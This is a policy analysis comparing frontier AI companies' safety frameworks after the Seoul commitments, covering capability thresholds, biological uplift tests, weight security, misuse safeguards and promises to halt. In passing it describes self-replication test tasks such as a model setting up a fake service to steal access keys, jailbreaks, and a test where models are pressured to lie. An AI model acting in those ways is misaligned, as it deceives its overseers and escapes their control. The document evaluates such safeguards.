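A company whose models cannot do anything catastrophic may not need an elaborate plan for when they can. Cohere (2025) made a version of this argument when it announced its framework, writing that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments face when they use AI. It would deal with risks that are "known, measured, or observable". Cohere did not say which risks it considered speculative, but they presumably include a model acting autonomously or escaping control, which its framework does not list.

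Cohere (2025) concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", given what language models do well and how they fail. It judges each harm in the setting where a business would use the model. For example, it considers a discriminatory outcome highly likely when a client's human resources department uses a model to summarise job applicants' CVs. It considers it unlikely that someone would use a model to write malware, because businesses normally control what employees do with company software. Cohere acknowledges that the risks would differ if the same model were used in a consumer chatbot.

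This is a sensible way to manage a business product, but it has a serious gap as an answer to the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks, and the text contains no exception for risks that a company considers speculative or for companies that sell to businesses. Severe risks are often unlikely, so a company that starts from what is likely will leave many of them out. The Seoul text does let a company consider where its models are used when it sets thresholds. Cohere could therefore have argued that its setting makes a catastrophe harder to bring about and set its thresholds accordingly, but METR found no capability thresholds in its framework.

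The setting also offers less protection than Cohere's ratings imply. When a customer runs a model on its own servers, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment and leaves monitoring to the customer. Cohere therefore cannot observe the controls that are supposed to make misuse unlikely.

Cohere could also have said that its models fall short of the Seoul definition of frontier AI, as NVIDIA later did for its own. Instead, Cohere described its framework as part of its Seoul commitments and called its models "cutting-edge" in it. Having signed the commitments and claimed to be fulfilling them, Cohere can't easily argue that they didn't apply.

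A better version of the argument is that a smaller company needs some threshold but can keep the rest of its framework short. Magic's framework, from July 2024, is an example. According to Bengio and colleagues, Magic set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. If a model crosses one, Magic will test it for dangerous capabilities and introduce security measures and other safeguards, or halt development. The framework covers autonomous replication and automated AI research as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Running a benchmark takes few resources, so a company with modest models can postpone the more demanding work until a model crosses a threshold. Cohere could have added a rule like this in a paragraph, without claiming that its models were close to dangerous.

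Companies writing their first framework are also normally far from the danger, because if-then rules are meant to be written in advance. Lower capability is therefore a reason for fewer pages and cheaper tests, but not for leaving out thresholds. The argument is even weaker for Meta and xAI, which Wildeford listed among the leading AI companies at the time of the summit.

### Something for outsiders to criticise

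A published framework can also be useful because outsiders can criticise it. Alaga and colleagues expected public grading to reveal shortcomings, give companies that wanted to look responsible a reason to fix them, and let regulators practise judging frameworks before any law required them to. This is only possible once a company has published something. In October 2024, SaferAI could say little about xAI except that there was nothing to assess, but in February 2025 readers were arguing about whether particular thresholds in xAI's draft were too high.

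The deadline greatly increased the number of documents open to this treatment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with a framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled during the year. The seven deadline companies account for the whole increase.

These documents also differ in ways that could be informative. Most address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues found in their 2026 report that companies define levels of risk differently, test at different intervals, and leave different margins between the test result that triggers an alarm and the threshold itself. Some would delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development. The 2025 update suggested that this variety makes it harder to agree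 on common standards but may eventually reveal which approaches work best. Johnston had hoped for the same thing but was disappointed by what he found.

There is very little evidence so far about how the frameworks work in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders rarely assess whether companies follow their frameworks, that no standard external audit exists, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The clearest example of frameworks in use comes from 2025, when three companies that had adopted frameworks early, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

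Criticism does not reliably lead to improvement either. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that one purpose of the summits was to give companies a place to present and improve their frameworks. In Paris, companies presented them in hotels away from the summit, at events that the participating organisations had hastily arranged. Companies that met the deadline therefore got less scrutiny from governments than the promise had led them to expect. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

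That finding counts against the hope that published frameworks steadily get better. It also shows one reason to publish them, since outsiders can catch a company weakening a promise only if they know what the promise was. Lawmakers have also modeled legal requirements on the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues observed that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adjustment from a retreat when a company publishes no change log and gives no reasons. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly.

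## How precisely each group defined dangerous capabilities

Critics complained most often about vague thresholds, and the frameworks themselves are the best evidence on that. Most of them have a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. The threshold is more precise the clearer it is what the company would have to observe before it had to conclude that a model had crossed it.

A precise threshold can still be badly placed. If a company promised to act once terrorists had used its model to kill a million people, nobody could dispute whether that had happened, but the company would be acting far too late. A well-placed threshold is one that a model reaches shortly before it becomes seriously dangerous. Readers can judge how precise a threshold is from the framework's wording alone, but judging whether it is well placed also requires evidence about models and attackers, which companies had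 little of in 2023 or 2025.

### The early thresholds

Anthropic got the best reviews of the early companies, but its first biological threshold was the least specific of the three. Under Anthropic's version 1.0, a model reached AI Safety Level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic did not say how large an increase was substantial, whom the model would have to help, or which test would show the increase. It planned to work with biosecurity experts to settle these questions by describing the most likely attacks, deciding which abilities would raise the risk too far, and then designing tests for warning signs.

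Two details made the threshold firmer. It covered abilities that someone could bring out with extra work for less than 1% of the original training cost, so Anthropic could not call a model safe just because it refused dangerous requests. Anthropic also left other companies' language models out of the comparison, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic was far more precise about models that might copy themselves. It listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, so three successes in fifty tries could be enough. An outsider could have run this test in 2023, although Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to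 change them.

OpenAI defined its four grades for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by whom a model helps and what they can make with it:

- **Medium:** an expert gets meaningfully better help with creating a known threat.
- **High:** an expert can develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, can create a threat.
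- **Critical:** an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone at all can create a known one, or the model can complete the whole process without human help.

OpenAI gave a reason for each grade and sketched some tests. In one, biology students write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, with a search engine alone or with a search engine and GPT. If GPT makes no difference, the model's grade is low. But the results are placeholders ("X% vs X%"), and OpenAI did not say how large a difference would make the grade high. It called its estimates of the levels speculative.

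Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two biological thresholds. A model crossed the first if it significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and the second if it significantly enabled someone with at least a PhD to develop new ones that could do severe harm. Google DeepMind promised tests that would detect when a model was still a six-fold increase in effective computing power, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a threshold. It had not yet written the tests, but aimed to have the framework working by early 2025. The framework had no threshold for chemical weapons, though a later version might add one.

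### The deadline thresholds

METR quotes the biological or chemical thresholds of five companies that wrote their frameworks for a government deadline. The table shows them alongside the thresholds from the early frameworks. Where a company has several levels, the table uses the one that comes closest to describing help for a non-expert.

| Company | What the company would have to observe | Compared with | Pass mark |
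|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Search engines and textbooks, but not rivals' models | Tests still in development |
| OpenAI (2023), "high" | Someone with basic training can create a threat thanks to meaningfully better help | Textbooks and search engines | Sample tests with blank results |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | A non-expert can develop a known biological threat and so do more severe harm | "Other means" | Promised |
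| Meta (2025) | A small group with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory work | What the group could do without the model | None in the threshold |
| Microsoft (2025), "critical" | A low-skilled person faces significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering a known weapon | Not stated at this level | None in the threshold |
| Amazon (2025) | A non-expert can reliably produce and deploy a weapon with the model's interactive instruction | Public research and tools, such as internet search | None in the threshold |
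| G42 (2025) | Someone with only introductory biology can develop a biological weapon with the model's advice or automation | Not stated in the threshold | None in the threshold |
| xAI (2025 draft) | The model reaches a given score on published tests | Scores of human experts or GPT-4 | Example figures |

On this evidence, the thresholds in frameworks written for government deadlines were no vaguer than those in earlier ones. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all said whom a model would have to help and with what, which Anthropic had not done in 2023. Microsoft's scale closely resembled OpenAI's. Both used the same four grades and distinguished experts from novices and known threats from new ones. OpenAI's was more detailed because it included reasons and sample tests. Microsoft kept its thresholds qualitative, explaining that this gave it flexibility while the science was at an early stage.

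Small differences in wording also affect where a threshold falls. Microsoft's "high" grade applies when a model meaningfully helps someone with a scientific or technical education to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI's applies when a model helps someone who may have taken only one introductory course, but only to create the threat, not deliver it. A model must be more capable to help a beginner than a graduate, and more capable to help with delivery as well as production, so it could reach either company's threshold first. It would probably reach Amazon's last, because there the model must enable a non-expert to produce and deploy the weapon *reliably*.

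In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi was glad that the document existed but called it very vague in several places. The review also called the "critical" thresholds too high, a separate fault that more precise wording would not have fixed. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a later post in the same series, complained that Anthropic still had not defined its higher levels. Anthropic had promised to define the next level before it trained a model that reached Level 3, so it had not yet broken that promise. But those levels had no thresholds yet, so no one could judge whether they were precise or set at the right point.

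### What counts as significant help

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds of six members of this industry body: the three early companies and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. By then all three early companies had revised their frameworks. The Forum found that the thresholds were slight variations on one question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other available resources. It also acknowledged that every company described the necessary help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and so had to judge for itself how much was too much. This admission is credible because the Forum has little reason to exaggerate its own members' vagueness.

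A company could settle the matter with an uplift study, an experiment that gives one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary resources, then compares how well they do on a task that stands in for part of making a weapon. To make the threshold precise, the company would state in advance how large a difference counts as significant, such as novices with the model succeeding twice as often. None of the eight companies in the table set a figure like this for biology. OpenAI came closest with its sample tests, but left out the numbers.

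The Forum reasonably argued in its members' defence that one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and that nobody yet knew which combination of tests would. Good advice from a model may also be of little use to an attacker without a laboratory or materials. These are good reasons not to base the decision on a single number, but they don't justify leaving numbers out altogether. Anthropic's placeholder tasks for autonomy show that a company can publish a provisional test and improve it later.

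Thresholds also depend on what the company compares the model with, and Anthropic's first framework was more substantial on this point than most later ones. The Forum described the problem with comparing a new model only with what is currently available. As other tools improve, each new model seems to add little, even while its own abilities become more dangerous. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and existing tools. If a rival's free chatbot counts as an existing tool, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to reach every time the rival improves it. Anthropic had ruled this out in 2023 by excluding rivals' models. The other early frameworks, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had not, since neither "existing resources" nor "other means" clearly excludes such models.

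### Meta's scenarios

Few companies in either group stated their concerns as clearly as Meta, which started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent. It named three for chemical and biological weapons, ranging from the spread of known weapons among people with low or moderate skill to the development of biological weapons with new capabilities. Under these it listed five threat scenarios. In the one shown in the table, a small group can "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols, which a company could study by watching novices attempt harmless versions of the work. For its cyber outcomes, Meta also gave examples of the abilities a model would need, such as completing complex hacking challenges at a professional's level.

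However, the critical threshold is harder to check because a model must "uniquely enable" a scenario, a condition Meta does not explain. Meta would have to establish both that the group could succeed with the model and that it could not succeed without it. The second finding can change even if the model stays the same, for instance when a competitor releases a similar one.

A marginal-risk clause judges a model's risk relative to what competitors' models or existing tools already allow. Comparing a model with textbooks is a mild and reasonable form of this, because a company should not have to withhold information that libraries already provide. Meta's wording goes further and could make its threshold depend on its least careful competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not deadline companies, also later adopted marginal-risk clauses for their safeguards.

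### Numbers that may not track danger

xAI's draft seems to be the most precise document in either group. It listed four biological tests, each with an example threshold and a reference score:

| Test | Example threshold | Reference score | Threshold as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% (average expert virologist) | 68% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 79% |
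| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | 50% | 79% (human experts) | 63% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | 52% |

Anyone with access to the model could run these tests and compare the results with the table. But the draft writes each threshold as "X%" and gives the figure only as an example, so xAI had not committed to any of them. It is also unclear from METR's quotations what would happen if a model crossed one. xAI wrote that its model, Grok, would apply heightened safeguards to requests that posed a foreseeable risk of mass violence, so the safeguards depended on what a user asked rather than on the model's scores.

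xAI's threshold of 65% on WMDP-Bio was precise, but it was unclear what the score was meant to measure. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier, scored well above 65%, so if the threshold was for a model's underlying knowledge, any leading model of early 2025 would probably have crossed it already. The threshold makes more sense for a model with its safeguards switched on, which should refuse to answer and therefore score badly. xAI wrote that such tests could measure both a model's dangerous abilities and its resistance to misuse, so either reading is possible. A high score would mean dangerous knowledge on the first reading and weak safeguards on the second.

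The examples were cautious in one respect. All four are below the reference scores, so xAI would not have waited for its model to match human experts. False alarms would probably have been common, because answering virology questions is easier than making a weapon, but a false alarm is better than missing a threat this severe. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI dropped the figures from its August 2025 framework.

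Magic had used numbers in 2024, though not for biology. Its biological threshold was a model that could help a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or help an expert make a new biological threat. One of its cyberattack thresholds was a model that cut an expert attacker's costs to a tenth or less. Another was a model that gave a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic would have to estimate whether a model met either cyberattack threshold, because it could not observe this directly without attacking real infrastructure. It described these thresholds as illustrative.

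Magic began testing a model for dangerous capabilities when it reached certain benchmark scores, which were easy to check. But the benchmarks measured general ability, so a model might become useful to a bioweapons maker before it scored high enough to trigger the tests. Magic reduced this risk by promising to develop detailed tests for all the threats in its framework, with advice from experts, before it deployed frontier coding models.

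NVIDIA's risk scores are the furthest from a capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability. They call the scoring system sophisticated but could not see a connection between the formula and any particular scenario of harm. Multiplying the factors can also give very different risks the same score. If each factor were rated from 1 to 5, a very unlikely catastrophe with middling observability would score 1 × 5 × 3 = 15, and so would a frequent but trivial fault (5 × 1 × 3), though a company that needs to prevent catastrophes has to treat the two differently. Without a capability threshold, NVIDIA could use the formula to rank risks but not to decide when to act on one.

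### Whether biology is a fair example

Definitions of other dangers were similarly mixed. The early companies used a few numbers outside biology. OpenAI's "medium" grade for cyberattacks gave the example of a model that more than doubled attackers' speed on important tasks, and one of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research gave the example of tripling the pace of progress in algorithms. But Meta used a number too, in a cyber scenario about finding software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more. Amazon specified an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. G42's cyber threshold was the weakest of those METR quotes, a single sentence about automating powerful attacks that could cause "critical damage". It didn't specify the attacker's skill or the size of the damage.

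Five of the seven companies that wrote frameworks for government deadlines set thresholds about as precise as those in the earlier frameworks. The other two, Cohere and NVIDIA, set no thresholds, which matters more than any difference in wording.

### SaferAI's scores

Two of the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues scored are relevant here: risk identification, and risk analysis and evaluation. The score for risk analysis also reflects whether a company will stop if it can't meet its own safety targets.

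| Company | Group | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early | 32% | 28% |
| Anthropic | Early | 26% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Early | 22% | 21% |
| Magic | Interim | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | Interim | 7% | 7% |
| Meta | Deadline | 23% | 27% |
| xAI | Deadline | 22% | 21% |
| G42 | Deadline | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | Deadline | 11% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Deadline | 14% | 11% |
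| Microsoft | Deadline | 7% | 13% |
| Cohere | Deadline | 7% | 5% |

The simple averages for each group depend heavily on where Magic and Naver go:

| Group | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Early (3) | 27% | 23% |
| Early and interim (5) | 20% | 18% |
| Deadline (7) | 14% | 16% |
| Deadline without G42 (6) | 14% | 16% |
| Deadline with capability thresholds (5) | 16% | 19% |

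The early companies score about seven points higher on risk analysis than the deadline companies. If Magic and Naver are counted as early because they also published before 2025, the lead shrinks to about two points, which is too small to mean much. Leaving out Cohere and NVIDIA instead shrinks it to about four. Excluding G42, which had SaferAI's help with its framework, makes almost no difference.

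The lead on risk identification is larger, and more of it remains when Magic and Naver are included, though it falls from twelve points to five. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and AI research. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left out a danger. Cohere did explain why it excluded autonomy and nuclear risks, arguing that research on their likelihood was immature. It also scored highest of the twelve companies for prioritising risks by likelihood and severity. The deadline group did best at describing how harm might occur, where Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) had the two highest scores.

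Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for describing their thresholds in words. Google DeepMind scored 25%, mainly because most of its thresholds had a single level instead of several. That is a questionable reason for a lower score, since one clear level can be more precise than four vague ones. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds.

Some of these marks depend on later revisions. OpenAI got credit for a threshold that is in its revised framework but was not in the 2023 beta. To meet it, AI would have to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. xAI's 21% is for a framework that lacks the thresholds its draft contained.

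### How much risk each company would accept

A company should base its capability thresholds on its risk tolerance. Once it has decided what probability of catastrophe it will accept, it can work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level. Without a risk tolerance, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or too low.

Companies that wrote their frameworks for government deadlines did comparatively well at setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. Meta did best because it named the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area of risk, which earned it 75% for describing its tolerance in words. In its revised framework, xAI set a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it set no equivalent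 for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% for its description because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

All of these describe how bad an outcome would have to be, but not how likely it may be. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a one-in-ten chance of that each year is a much greater risk than a one-in-a-million chance. No company in either group stated a risk tolerance that combined likelihood with severity or described how it would set one. Meta wrote only that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of 10%.

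## Safeguards and promises to stop

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has to protect the model's weights from theft and keep users from misusing the deployed model. If it can't do both well enough, it has to stop developing or deploying the model. Stelling and colleagues score plans for safeguards under risk treatment, one of their four dimensions. The early companies lead the deadline companies there by about 17 percentage points, the widest gap in any dimension.

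### Protecting model weights

Most other safeguards depend on security. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and block suspicious users, but someone who steals the weights can undo the training and use the model unobserved.

Most companies' thresholds are at or near the point where a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known biological weapon. The table shows whom each company planned to keep from getting such a model's weights, and how. It is based mainly on the texts that METR collected in March 2025.

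| Company | Thieves it aims to stop | Measures it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Level 3) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and states using untargeted methods | Criteria to meet, such as threat modelling and plans for audits |
| OpenAI (2023) | Not stated | Steps it "might" need, such as limiting access to named people |
| Google DeepMind (version 2.0) | Professional but opportunistic hackers | A recommended security level, without specific controls |
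| G42 (level 2) | Organised crime, terrorists and state-sponsored groups | Measures tied to its four security levels |
| Microsoft ("high" risk) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Encrypted weights, restricted access, simulated attacks |
| Amazon | Not stated | Named encryption standards, hardware security tokens, isolated networks |
| Meta ("high" risk) | Not stated | Access only for a core research team |
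| xAI (2025 draft) | A "motivated non-state actor" | None |

Google DeepMind took its security levels from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which grades security by the attacker it should defeat. Level 2 should stop most professional opportunists, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for its biological and cyber thresholds and level 3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research. It recommended level 4 for a model that could automate such research, but wrote that the whole field would have to adopt that level. It used RAND's goals but not the report's concrete measures, though an outside specialist could still judge its security against the public scale. Microsoft's goal for a "high" risk model is close to RAND's level 3, a step above what Google DeepMind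 recommended for a similar danger.

G42's goals are the most ambitious, but its levels are so similar that it's unclear what G42 would add as its models became more dangerous. Level 2 already covers state-sponsored thieves. Levels 3 and 4 use almost the same words to call for security that can resist concerted attempts with state support.

Amazon gave the most technical detail, nearly three pages. It encrypts model data with AES-256, a widely used standard, and keeps the keys in a service certified to a US federal standard. Staff log in with hardware tokens, and training runs on isolated networks. An auditor could check each of these controls.

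Amazon presents the security controls it lists as its current practices. It promises to apply security measures once a model crosses a threshold, but doesn't specify which of them would be new. Crossing the threshold would change nothing if the existing controls are enough, and Amazon hasn't described what it would add if they aren't. The detailed list is good evidence that Amazon knows how to secure a model, and Amazon will probably train future models on the same systems. But the list is a weak commitment about those models, because Amazon could replace any of the controls without breaking a promise.

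Anthropic was also most specific about the security measures it already had. For Level 2, which covered its models in February 2025, it described controls in six areas, from its supply chain to its offices. For Level 3, it mostly described the required result. It would have to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. Unlike Amazon, Anthropic explained what its next level of security had to achieve and against whom. It had no security goal for Level 4.

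Microsoft came closest to combining a goal with named measures for models it didn't yet have, though it didn't firmly commit to them. It wrote that its requirements for "critical" models "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data could leave the network, which would slow down anyone copying the weights.

Stelling and colleagues mark the measures and the goals separately. For measures, the early companies average 35% and the deadline companies 31%, or 24% without Amazon. Amazon gets 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, G42 34%, Google DeepMind 25%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0% each. For goals, the deadline companies average 49% and the early companies 45%. G42 has the highest mark (90%), which seems generous given how little separates its upper levels. OpenAI has the lowest mark of the early companies (10%) because it doesn't state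 how much security would be enough.

The frameworks written for government deadlines were not, as a group, clearly thinner than earlier ones on securing model weights. Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud businesses, and any company writing about security can draw on decades of established practice.

### Preventing misuse of deployed models

Companies have less to copy on misuse safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the best score, which is only 40%. The companies that wrote frameworks for government deadlines score from 15% (Cohere) to 30% (G42), with an average of 23%.

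The safeguards are much the same across companies. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, and sometimes limit access to trusted users. The frameworks differ more in how a company would decide that these measures were good enough.

Anthropic's Level 3 standard requires tests in which people imitate attackers. The tests must show that someone with realistic resources is "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must also quickly find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range. This is close to what Stein-Perlman had asked for, although "highly unlikely" and "greatly" leave room for argument.

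G42's goal is similar. At its second level, even "a determined actor" should not be able to reliably get advice on weapons from the model. Stelling and colleagues give G42 50% for defining its misuse safeguards, the same as all three early companies. For evidence that the safeguards would work, G42 gets 0% and the early companies get 25%.

Microsoft and Meta would apply safeguards until the model's risk was back at "medium" or "moderate". OpenAI had a similar rule in 2023, so their frameworks are no thinner than OpenAI's was on this point. The weakness in all three is that the company assesses its own model's risk. Google DeepMind instead relied on a procedure in which its staff would write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve it before general release.

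According to Stelling and colleagues, no company in either group set a measurable standard for judging whether a safeguard is sufficient, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI comes near in its revised framework, where it promises an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but doesn't give the thresholds.

xAI seems to be an exception. In a passage from its revised framework that METR quotes, xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is a measurable standard, even though Stelling and colleagues give xAI 0% for numerical ones. But the questions come from an internal test, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The standard may also be too weak against a persistent user. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried twenty times would have about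 a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

xAI set a second limit for honesty. Its model may lie in just under half of the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie, and still qualify for deployment. A number makes a standard easier to check, but it doesn't make it strict.

### Promises to halt

The Seoul signatories promised to stop in an extreme case. They also agreed, in the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, to set out explicit processes for continuing work on a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest mark for a policy of this kind, 50%, to four companies, two of which are deadline companies.

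| Company | What it would do | What weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | "Pause training" of models at least as capable as one it cannot yet secure; withdraw a deployed model if nothing else works | Executives may approve temporary measures instead, if these give the same assurance |
| OpenAI (revised) | "Halt further development" of a "critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders can accept any remaining risk |
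| Meta | "Stop development" at the critical threshold; not release a high-risk model | The model must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| xAI (revised) | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | "May", and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

Anthropic's promise was the most practical, because it described what would happen on the way to a halt. It could block some of a model's answers or move the weights to an isolated network while it built the full safeguards. If such measures failed, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. (Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026.)

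OpenAI's 2023 framework was simpler and in one way firmer, because it tied deployment and further development directly to a model's grade after safeguards. In the revised version, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether safeguards are sufficient, after advisers make a recommendation.

Meta's clause seems to match the Seoul promise, but its procedure has a gap. If a model appears to make a catastrophe possible, Meta will pause development and look for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds one, it will add new threat scenarios to its framework and grade the model again. A model could leave the critical category without being changed, because Meta had found another obstacle for attackers. That is reasonable if the obstacle is real, such as a material that attackers can't buy, but Meta would be making the judgement when it had the most to gain from continuing.

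xAI's wording does not meet the Seoul promise. It gives the company permission to shut a system down, which it already had, and the shutdown is only temporary. It is hard to see why this earns 50% when Stelling and colleagues normally mark discretionary language down.

Microsoft and G42, two other deadline companies, score only 25% despite much firmer wording. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, "we will pause development and deployment". G42 must restrict deployment if its misuse safeguards fall short and pause development if its security falls short. Both companies decide for themselves what is sufficient, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft's wording is one of the closest to the Seoul text in either group.

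The remaining companies promised less. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that it can't make safe enough, but METR found no condition under which it would stop developing one. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when a pause would be necessary. Cohere's framework has no halt clause. Google DeepMind, which published its framework early, scores only 10%. Version 3.0 of that framework lists conditions under which the company may continue, but introduces them with "for example", so failing to meet them would not clearly oblige it to stop.

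Magic made the promise that outsiders could check most easily. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of coding ability, before Magic had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic would halt further development until it had them. This trigger needs almost no interpretation, although it concerns missing tests rather than a danger Magic has found.

For halt policies overall, the early companies average 37% and the deadline companies 29%. The difference would be even smaller if Microsoft and G42 had received the same mark as xAI.

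### Wording that lets companies do less

Discretionary language appears in all three groups. OpenAI listed security steps it "might" take in 2023, Magic wrote that it "may" monitor its models' outputs, and Microsoft used "as appropriate" three times in the passage on misuse that METR quotes. Some of this is sensible, since a company can't know in 2025 which filter will work best in 2027. Discretion is more harmful in a promise to stop, because the company will decide whether to use it just when it has the most to lose by stopping.

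Marginal-risk clauses can weaken a promise even when the rest of the wording is firm. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" affects whether a model reaches the threshold at all. Anthropic's clause applies later, once a model needs stronger safeguards. If a competitor has passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would add little risk. OpenAI's revised framework also lets the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added a similar provision that lets it treat a model's security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

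There is a serious argument for these clauses. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a competitor's unprotected model, a developer that puts strict safeguards on its own model will lose money and customers while preventing little harm. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage for this reason.

The main argument against these clauses is that they can lower standards one company at a time. Suppose three companies each block 99% of misuse attempts, and one cuts its protection to 90%. The second can then argue that matching it would add little risk, and the third can argue this even more strongly. Each decision looks small, but once all three have cut to 90%, ten times as many attempts succeed on each model. The argument for the clauses also assumes that attackers can obtain and use the competitor's model, and the company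 that wants to relax its safeguards judges whether they can.

If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The other clauses quoted here have no such condition. This would make the decision visible, but it would not meet the Seoul text's standard of keeping risk below a fixed level. Johnston criticised Meta and Google DeepMind for making safety depend on commercial pressures or competitors, but Anthropic and OpenAI included similar exceptions. Marginal-risk clauses therefore don't distinguish the early frameworks from the deadline ones.

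### Where the gap in SaferAI's scores comes from

If the deadline companies nearly match the early ones on weight security and halt clauses, something else must explain the 17-point gap in risk treatment. These are the scores behind it:

| Group | Risk treatment scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% | 35% |
| Interim | Magic 8%, Naver 8% | 8% |
| Deadline | Microsoft 28%, G42 24%, Amazon 23%, Meta 20%, NVIDIA 14%, Cohere 12%, xAI 5% | 18% |

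Anthropic alone doesn't account for the gap, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind average about 33% without it. But the two groups' scores overlap, since Microsoft, in the deadline group, scores one point higher than Google DeepMind. If Magic and Naver count as early, the early average falls to 24% and its lead shrinks to six points. Leaving out G42, which had SaferAI's help, lowers the deadline average by only one point.

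Stelling and colleagues publish the marks and weights for every criterion, so it is possible to calculate how much each part of risk treatment contributes to the gap:

| Part of risk treatment | Early average | Deadline average | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 35% | 31% | 0.7 |
| Preventing misuse | 40% | 23% | 3.1 |
| Preventing loss of control | 22% | 5% | 2.6 |
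| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 41% | 17% | 4.9 |
| Checking that safeguards still work | 36% | 10% | 5.3 |
| Sharing test results | 61% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Watching for new risks after release | 8% | 20% | -0.6 |

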